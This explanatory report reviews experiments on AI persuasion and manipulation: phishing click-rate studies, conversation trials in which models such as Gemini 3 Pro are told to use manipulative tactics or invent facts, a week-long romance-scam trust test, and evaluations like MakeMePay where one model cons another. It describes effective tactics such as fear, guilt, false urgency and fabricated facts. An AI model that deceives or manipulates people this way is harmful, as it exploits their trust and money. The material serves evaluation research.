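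Evaluators of AI persuasion could test writing skill separately from skill at choosing facts and an approach. In one condition, a model and a human would argue for the same conclusion with the same facts, which compares how well they write. In another, each would choose the facts and the approach, which is closer to what a manipulator would do. A model that only matches humans in the first condition could still outperform them in the second.

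*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails and QR-code phishing on employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, the study had 36,699 participants. Click rates passed 30% in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and some of the AI-written emails did better than traditional ones. So click rates on AI-written emails can also be high outside a study of volunteers, which is another reason not to treat 10% as typical of workplaces.

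### A test on older volunteers

In 2025, Heiding worked with journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older, unpaid volunteers in California, who belonged to a seniors' community or a seniors' computer club. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported that about 11% clicked. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) explains that the volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Anyone who clicked immediately saw a page explaining the study.

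The 11% is the share of people who clicked on at least one email, and each person received up to three. Of the 268 emails, 12 (4.5%) drew a click. The 4.5% is the figure to compare with the 54% and the 10%, because recipients in those studies received only one email each. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", although none of them lost money and the study recorded only clicks.

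The researchers also report that recipients clicked on 8 of the 91 emails written by Meta's AI (8.8%) and none of the 33 written by OpenAI's model. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's model writes less convincing phishing emails, because even a true click rate of 9% would produce no clicks in a sample of 33 about one time in 20. The chatbots' emails also told different stories, which may have affected the click rate more than the choice of model did.

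The test had no generic or human-written email for comparison, so it shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing, but not whether they click more than younger people or more than they would on ordinary scams. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their figures are too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. But expecting emails from researchers could also have made some people more likely to click, as it may have in the study of 101 recruits.

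### Asking people instead of sending the email

Some researchers avoid sending personalised phishing emails to real targets. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured suspicion ratings instead of clicks because they thought a direct test on the targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. Francia, Hansen and colleagues also used a survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), but their participants judged emails about their own working lives.

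The 180 participants, all working adults in the United States, knew that the emails were simulated phishing written by AI. They supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each of them at four levels of personalisation. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, while the highest added the person's name, job title and responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. Participants then said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

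The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. Both middle levels were at about 36%, and neither clearly differed from the lowest. Like other stated intentions, these percentages can't be compared with click rates. The increase is more informative, because the same people judged all four levels. The share rose by a factor of about 1.3, somewhat below the 1.8 among comparable staff in Braunschweig.

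Participants' comments suggest why extra information does not always help. In 67% of the comments about personalisation, participants said it made an email more convincing, and in 33% they said it made one less convincing. Some emails mentioned a department that didn't exist or a task that the person never did, even though the participants had supplied the facts themselves. A model that relies on web searches may also confuse two people with the same name, as the models in Braunschweig sometimes did.

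When evaluators test personalised persuasion by giving a model a correct profile of each participant, they measure how persuasive the model is with accurate information. A manipulator may have less accurate information, and the errors could reduce a target's trust more than the correct details increase it. Evaluators could measure this effect by giving the model profiles with a few errors for a random half of the participants.

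### How the results age

These experiments took months or years to be published, and models kept improving in the meantime. The table lists the models that wrote the main AI emails in each study.

| Study | Model | Model released |
|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 |
| Francia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Czybik and colleagues | A version of Phi-4 | 2024 |

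No experiment described here measures what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. By December 2026, GPT-4 was more than three and a half years old, and the other models were about two years old or more. Phi-4 was also far weaker than the best models of its time. Francia and colleagues had finished collecting data by May 2025, 16 months before their paper appeared.

Newer models seem most likely to improve at finding the right facts about a person and choosing a story that fits them. Better prose may add few clicks, because GPT-4 already wrote about as well as a communications professional when both told the same story. The small models tested in Braunschweig had more room to improve, since the human writer used the same public information and got more than twice their click rate. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, and it produced better profiles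 than the small models did.

Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, in which the researchers sent phishing emails to 112 people. Emails written by GPT-4 had a click rate of 37%, and those written by human experts had a rate of 74%. In the 2024 experiment, both rates were 54%. AI appears to have gone from half as effective as human experts to equally effective in about a year.

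Only part of that change comes from the AI emails. Their click rate rose by 17 percentage points, while the rate for the human emails fell by 20. Human experts are unlikely to have become so much worse at writing them. The two experiments used different participants and human emails. If the earlier one had four groups of similar size, each had about 28 people, and chance alone could explain either the rise or the fall.

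Heiding and colleagues also judged that 71% of the AI-written emails needed no correction, up from 25% of the earlier AI-written emails. This is consistent with a real improvement in the models, but the researchers judged the emails themselves. The percentages for the earlier emails are also all multiples of 25, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

A developer can track progress more reliably by sending the same human-written message in every round of testing, to new people each time. Suppose a model and the human-written message both persuade 10% of participants in the first year. Two years later, a new model persuades 12%, but the same human-written message persuades only 6%. The new model is twice as persuasive as the human-written message, which the first model only matched, although the models' success rates differ by just two percentage points.

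## Conversation experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

In a conversation experiment, consenting participants talk with a model instructed to change their opinion. Most researchers measure the change in stated opinion, since there is no link to click as in a phishing simulation. Some also ask participants to sign a petition, give up part of their payment or install an app.

### Gemini 3 Pro against information cards

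Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, investment and health supplements in each of the UK, the US and India. They randomly divided participants into three groups of similar size. The control group read information cards, while the other two exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one group, but for the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The cards also argued for one side, so the model's effect could be larger if compared with no persuasion.

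Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Those who initially disagreed with the model or the cards counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The researchers then made two requests. The first, which cost nothing, was to sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second was to donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their chosen investments, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. Amounts in the UK and India were similar or adapted. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

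These percentages come from the published counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: existing view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: existing view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
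| Investment: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: existing view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on opinions about investments. It strengthened the views of 49% of people, compared with 17% for the cards, so it persuaded about three times as many. Akbulut and colleagues report this result as an odds ratio of 4.8, the largest they found, which is a ratio of odds and not of the number of people persuaded.

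Effects on actions were smaller. In the policy task, the share of people who agreed to sign a petition was 7 percentage points higher with the model told to manipulate than with the cards. The share who agreed to donate was 3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In the investment task, the share who staked their money was 10 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But people staked it on their own final choice of funds, so some may just have felt more confident after a long conversation.

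In the health task, the model that had only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The cards may have been unusually convincing, because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The model may also have been unusually dull, perhaps because of its safety training on health. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in the health task and 4.3 in the policy task. These weak results are poor evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

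All twelve outcomes also differed between at least two countries, and India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more likely to make commitments and pay money in the policy and health tasks, although their existing views strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they measure how often people in each country changed their minds or paid, not how much the model influenced them. Suppose 50% of Indian participants sign a petition after talking to the model and 45% after reading cards, while the British figures are 35% and 25%. More Indians sign, but the model's effect is 5 percentage points in India and 10 in Britain.

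### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal. Yet the two versions had almost the same success. The share of people who changed sides was about 3 percentage points higher with the manipulative version, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 points lower to 10 points higher.

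One likely reason is that a one-sided but honest argument already produced most of the persuasive effect. The tactics may also have counteracted each other. Participants were less likely to change their opinions in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic had a significant association with signing or donating. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Randomly assigning individual tactics to conversations would show which ones work.

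Errors in detecting the tactics could also hide a relationship. The checking model was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. A developer who counts tactics in transcripts has to decide what qualifies as, say, an exaggerated risk, and people disagree about this.

The researchers measured propensity only in the policy task. In the health task, 55% of people changed sides when the model was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it had only a goal. Manipulation can therefore make a model more persuasive in some settings, and counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for testing their effect.

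### Changing a mind and getting a signature

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get people to sign real petitions. The study recruited 14,779 UK adults, who talked with a model for about seven minutes. The model tried to get them to sign one of eight petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or, in the control group, discussed something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Counting these signatures is like counting password entries instead of clicks in a phishing exercise, except that the petitions were genuine.

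The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few versions to compare, the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate relationship is still possible.

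In the first experiment, telling models to give people information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. The effect on signing was about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, this strategy was the least effective of the eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best one. A developer who measured only opinions could therefore misjudge which model is more persuasive.

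The two effects may occur in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. An evaluator who tests only whether a model can win over opponents would miss its ability to get supporters to act. This may matter in fraud too, since someone who already wants to invest may need little encouragement.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

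In the phishing experiments, the human-written emails often came from one person who had spent a few minutes on each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a text conversation. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

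| Human persuaders | Their effect over the control (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. This is strong evidence that the AI's lead was not due to lazy or inexperienced opponents.

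Speed and length explain much of the lead. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, they couldn't determine which mattered more.

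The humans also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. These rules stopped them from using AI, but they probably made the AI's lead larger than it would be against campaigners or criminals who work from scripts. To measure what AI adds, evaluators could also compare it with humans who have a library of prepared messages.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The control group had a neutral chat with an AI instead. On average, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

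Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, which compares increases of 21.3p and 6.6p over the control group's average donation. The ratio between total donations would be lower. If the control group gave an average of 30p, for example, the totals would be 51.3p and 36.6p, a ratio of 1.4. The factor of three is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p.

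The task also differed greatly from the canvassers' normal work. Their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, the researchers paid them £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 6.6p. People who are good at asking for a substantial gift may not be especially good at persuading someone to give up 50p in a text chat.

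### A week of messages before a request

In a romance-investment scam, criminals build a friendship or romance by text and then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

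To test whether AI could do the trust-building, the researchers asked 22 people to exchange messages with two partners for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner (p = 0.007).

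The percentages correspond to 10 people who complied with the AI and 4 who complied with the human. Because every participant interacted with both partners, the strength of this evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact test gives p = 0.03. With any less overlap, p is at least 0.07. The app request is therefore suggestive evidence of an AI advantage, and the trust ratings are stronger evidence.

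The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the humans, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Phishing researchers would call this a difference in lures. A fair test would randomly assign which app each partner recommends.

The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did the task as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far more pressure to succeed. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests it was better at keeping a conversation going. AI could have this advantage over a busy person, but a full-time scammer might close much of the gap.

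Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew. Because each person chatted with both an AI and a human, the withdrawals didn't leave the AI and the humans with different audiences, as they could in other experiments. But the people who stayed were probably more interested in chatting with strangers than those who left, so both the AI and the humans may have had an easier audience.

### True and false arguments

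*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared honest with deceptive arguments. The 602 participants read messages instead of having a conversation. Each person gave an opinion on ten topics, such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat, and read an AI-written argument of 250 to 300 words on each. One group read only factual arguments, eight groups each read arguments that used a single deceptive tactic, and another read arguments that combined three tactics.

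When the message opposed the reader's view, two of the eight tactics changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. One was inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly. The other was exploiting uncertainty, for example by demanding that opponents prove a claim false. Messages with invented or selective facts moved opinions in the intended direction 69.7% of the time when they opposed the reader's view, compared with 35.2% when they supported it.

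Yeo and colleagues conclude that deception is most powerful when it contradicts what people believe. This conclusion is less convincing than their comparison of deception with factual arguments. Someone who starts at 6 on a seven-point scale can move up by only one point but down by five. People who give an unusually high answer also tend to give a lower one the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Both effects make opposing messages look stronger, whether or not they are deceptive.

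The researchers also chose topics on which many people were neutral, so the effects may be larger than they would be on topics such as abortion. They used only one message for each combination of tactic, topic and side, so a few well-written messages could have made a tactic seem more effective than it is. Some of the ten people interviewed separately doubted the invented numbers but accepted the argument because the overall story seemed plausible.

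Conversation experiments also suggest that false claims can be effective. In the quiz experiments reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, both models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, were better than paid humans at steering people towards wrong answers, but only Claude was better at steering them towards right ones.

In a larger set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with 19 models about political issues. They found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants seem to have trouble noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's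 claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up.

A model doesn't have to deceive people to persuade them, though. Gemini changed many minds in the policy and investment tasks even when its instructions forbade deception. There are honest arguments on both sides of most policy questions, but not for a worthless investment. Evaluators studying fraud therefore need some tasks in which an honest adviser would tell the participant to refuse.

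### How the setting may bias the results

Akbulut and colleagues accept that an online experiment is removed from real life. They tested only one-to-one text conversations and did not test highly personalised manipulation or people using a model to write campaign material. Phishing research suggests several other, more specific problems.

Conversation experiments probably overstate how many people a model would persuade out of all those it contacted, because participants have to pay attention. Many recipients of a phishing email never open it, whereas everyone who talked to Gemini exchanged at least five messages, and the people in the romance-scam study agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. If a model persuades 20% of the people who talk to it, but only 3% of those it contacts are willing to talk, it persuades 0.6% of the people it contacts.

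Some evidence suggests that people will keep talking without being forced to. In the political experiments with 19 models, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, though they had already signed up for a paid study. A better test would invite people to talk without paying them and count everyone invited, as most phishing exercises do.

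Attention can also change which format has the larger total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation by about 9. If twice as many people outside the experiment would read a short message as would hold a conversation, the message would change opinions more in total.

Payment may lead participants to give the answer they think the researchers want, which would also overstate the effect. In the study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026 to see whether their changes of opinion had lasted. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

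Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants wishing to please. This argument is good for the 1.9 points that remained but weaker for the 11 that disappeared, which could have been polite answers or real changes of mind that faded. In the earlier political experiments, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, so fading probably accounts for a good part of the loss. For donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision four and a half months later, but a scammer doesn't need a lasting effect because the victim's money is gone by then.

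Participants may also trust whatever appears on a research platform. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the investment task that they were testing a new investment platform, and told those in the policy task that local non-profits were partners in the study. To keep people from discovering that the non-profits were invented, they barred participants from leaving the browser window. Staff at NIST, by contrast, could look up the sender of a fake invoice. Preventing such checks probably makes deception easier, but these experiments can't show by how much, because no participant could check. The evaluator could measure the difference by letting a random half of the participants search the web before they decide.

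Low stakes probably make people more willing to comply as well. In the first petition experiment, the effects were smaller when the request took more effort or money. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, but it raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus and added only 2.3 clicks in a tedious task of up to 100 clicks that raised money for the organisation. The effect on donations persisted with larger bonuses of £2 to £4, where people gave 12p more than the control group, compared with 8p more across all bonus sizes. However, giving away part of a small bonus is still very different from giving away savings.

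The stakes could also bias results in the other direction. Researchers are not allowed to frighten people about their own bank accounts, as a criminal can. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, notes that most AI conversation experiments had not used deception, rapport-building or special training to make the models more persuasive. The romance-scam study and the political experiments have since tested some of these methods, but usually one at a time and under rules that protect participants. The results may therefore understate how much a determined manipulator could influence someone who is already listening.

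Finally, participants usually hear from only one side, which probably makes the model look more persuasive than it would be in practice. Outside the experiment, a voter also sees the other party's messages, and a fraud victim may get a warning from a bank or a relative. Most of the effect faded within months, perhaps because participants then heard the other side, although they could also have forgotten the conversation. *Phishing in Organizations* provides more direct evidence on warnings, which cut clicks by about two thirds.

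None of the conversation experiments described here randomly exposed people to an opposing message before they acted. Evaluators could show a random half of participants a short warning, or let them talk to a second model that argues the other side. Suppose 10% of people in the control groups act, with or without the warning. If 30% act after talking to the first model alone and 12% act when they also see the warning, the warning reduces the model's effect from 20 percentage points to 2.

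## Tests that replace the human target with a model or a judge

The comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers took nearly 19,000 conversations with paid participants, and a developer can't repeat that for every new version of a model. Many developers therefore use a second model as the target, which is much cheaper and faster. This also avoids deceiving people and lets developers test topics too dangerous to try on them, such as recruitment to terrorism.

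Using a model as the target is roughly like the hospital in the earlier example testing its fake emails on a program that imitates its staff. How well the results predict the staff's behavior depends on how accurately the program imitates them.

### A model that plays the victim

In MakeMePay, an older test from OpenAI, one model plays a con artist and another plays a person who has just received $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports 1,000 conversations for each con artist, always with GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, but it often asked for only two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research system collected the largest share of the available money, 21%.

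The target's instructions also affect the result. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay*, a public version of the test, offers three targets: a default one that is careful with money, a guarded one told to expect deception and never pay, and a generous one whose goal is to give its money away as soon as possible. Readers need to know which target the developer used to interpret a payment rate, just as they need to know the lure to interpret a click rate.

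A payment in MakeMePay is only a line of text in a chat. *From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test, PhishSim, which counts an attack as successful only if the simulated victim completes an action outside the conversation, such as submitting login details on a malicious site. The victim is still a model. Tewari and colleagues used the simulated attacks to develop a system that detects manipulation during a chat, and for that purpose varied and realistic attacks probably matter more than an accurate success rate.

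Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried MakeMePay on people, with GPT-4o as the con artist. In the control group, which had watched a video about the history of AI, 32.4% paid. Fan and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's 57%, where a model also played the target, and suggest that such tests may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

The comparison is weak because the 57% was for GPT-4.5, not GPT-4o, and Fan and colleagues' participants knew that no real money would change hands. The 32.4% also probably represents only 11 or 12 people. The simulated target paid more often than people did, but it didn't clearly lose more money. Participants who paid gave $60.82 on average, so the con artist collected about 20% of the maximum, close to the highest share in OpenAI's test.

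### A model that grades the attempt

In other tests, a judge model grades how persuasive a message or conversation is. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 (2024) tested spear phishing this way. One model tried to deceive a simulated target, and another graded the attempt.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, examined how reliable such judges are. They adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same 15 models. In one test, the judge picks the more persuasive of two written justifications. Its choices matched human verdicts 77% of the time, and a second judge ranked the 15 models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.97).

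In another test, the judge grades a whole conversation from 1 to 5, and the grade does not depend on whether the simulated target agreed to the request. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was only 0.73, and there were no human verdicts to check them against. The judge is not the message's intended target, and neither are the raters in laboratory studies of phishing emails.

### Counting attempts

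FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which produced the attempt rates mentioned earlier, counts only attempts, so it doesn't depend on how well a model imitates a victim. The February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, covers models that were about a year old by December 2026. On unambiguously harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had attempt rates near zero. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time at a low reasoning setting and about 25% at a high one, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because rates varied with the reasoning setting and rose and fell across Gemini Pro releases, a developer needs to repeat the test for each release and report the settings.

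Willingness also affects the scores in tests that are supposed to measure persuasive ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as a failed attempt. If A is the share of tasks on which a model argues as instructed, and S is the share of those attempts that succeed, then its score is roughly

A × S.

In one of the nine tests, a model has to argue for a false answer to a factual question, which a simulated reader then answers. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false answer instead of arguing for it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, the reader accepted it 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its score is therefore about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A less persuasive model that argued as instructed 90% of the time and succeeded in 63% of those attempts would score 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have cooperated mostly on the easier questions, so the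 91% could exaggerate its ability. But its low overall score doesn't show that it would be harmless if someone got it to cooperate.

Refusals partly explain why the nine tests rank the models so differently. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, rising to 0.34 when the researchers excluded refusals. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. Developers most need to assess models like these, whose ranking may depend largely on the choice of test.

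### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared how real and simulated people responded to messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour. The analysis covered 1,129 real Americans, 1,129 simulated participants based on those people's profiles, and 1,200 synthetic participants with invented profiles. All participants read a statement or chatted with an AI, and answered the same questions before and after.

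The table gives some of the average changes, as percentages of each scale:

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated from real profiles | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

Doudkin and colleagues found that the messages had large effects on simulated and synthetic participants but little effect on real people, which they call the "synthetic persuasion paradox". Using real profiles reduced the exaggeration, but the simulated changes were still 3.5 to 16 times the real ones. Because that ratio varies so much, a developer couldn't correct such results by dividing them all by the same number.

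The simulated participants also changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they had used, by about 21% of the scale. A short conversation can't change past behavior, and real people's answers stayed almost the same. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models gave socially desirable answers.

The researchers had earlier tested seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that worked best. With real people, those four made almost no difference. For some outcomes, the strategies that worked better on synthetic participants worked worse on people, with correlations as low as −0.97. But each correlation compares only four strategies, so this is weak evidence that the simulated ranking was backwards. The researchers never tried the three rejected strategies on people, so nobody knows whether one of them would have worked better.

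In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then imitated each person, using the person's initial opinion, demographic details and answers to a personality questionnaire. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and they chose neutral answers too often. They also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. When the models weren't given the initial opinions, all six failed to predict the final ones.

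The errors in this study were less one-sided than those in the environmental study, perhaps because the comments supported different sides. The environmental messages all supported a cause that a model may treat as the right answer.

Simulated targets may also vary too little. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from an AI persuader. About half barely moved, while the others moved a long way early on and then partly drifted back. A naive persuader swayed an ordinary simulated target too easily. The researchers built a new target that keeps track of several related beliefs, and it moved slightly away from that persuader's position. A judge scored how human-like the behaviour was out of 100, giving the new target 81, real people 80 and the ordinary target 65.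 These scores are encouraging, but the judge was also a model. Changing the simulated target also changed the ranking of the persuaders.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, propose varying the targets with mathematical rules for how people respond to evidence. One such rule, for a claim that is either true or false, is

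new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. Suppose a target thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then sees evidence four times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The target's new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A more stubborn target with β = 0.5 would reach only 2 to 1, or 67%. In simulations based on old London criminal trials, large models could follow such rules when instructed, but small ones struggled. An evaluator could therefore test a persuader on stubborn and gullible targets, but would still need data from people to know how common each type is.

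For phishing, it also matters whether the target replies at all. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, compared simulated email users with email records from Enron and an internet standards organisation. Left alone, the simulated users gradually stopped initiating conversations. When the researchers added some real messages to keep them going, the simulated users wrote too many emails. Miao and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them too likely to respond. A simulated employee might therefore answer a phishing email that a real employee would ignore.

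Some evidence is more favourable to simulated targets. In a test for *Ψ-Bench* (2026), the same persuader talked with people and with simulated clients based on those people's profiles. A judge model gave the persuader similar scores for effectiveness, 7.85 with people and 7.50 with simulated clients. But these scores are the judge's ratings of the conversations and don't measure how far people changed their minds. The test also used only one persuader, so it can't show whether tests with simulated clients would rank several persuaders correctly.

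### A validation test

To find out whether a simulator is useful, an evaluator can give the same messages to people and to simulated people. In this invented example, three models and a plain leaflet each encourage people to move their savings into a new fund:

| Message | Real people who comply | Simulated people who comply |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 4% | 20% |
| Model A | 5% | 35% |
| Model B | 7% | 50% |
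| Model C | 10% | 70% |

The simulator ranks all four messages correctly, so it would help a developer choose which model to study further. But it overstates the compliance rate for model C by a factor of seven. It also estimates model C's effect over the leaflet at 50 percentage points, when the real effect is 6.

Suppose half of the real participants are over 60. Model C persuades 15% of them and 5% of the younger half, while the simulator gives 70% for both groups. A developer who looked only at the overall ranking would miss that older participants are three times as likely to comply. Averages can hide errors about individuals too. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini's errors almost cancelled out, but its predictions were typically wrong by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

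The validation needs many messages and many people. A simulator that ordered four messages at random would get the whole order right one time in 24. The evaluator would need about 1,350 real people for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7% and 10%. Comparing two random halves of the real participants also helps, because a simulator can't be expected to match people more closely than they match one another.

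Checking that a simulator sounds human is not enough to validate it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists earlier validation methods, including asking people whether a text came from a human or an AI. A simulator could pass that test with natural replies and still give away money far more easily than a person would.

### Choosing what to test on people

Simulated targets are most useful for narrowing down a long list of options to test on people. Suppose a developer has 50 sets of instructions for a persuasion test but can test only six on people. It could choose the four that work best on simulated targets and two at random from the rest. If the random ones persuade people just as well, the simulation isn't helping the developer choose.

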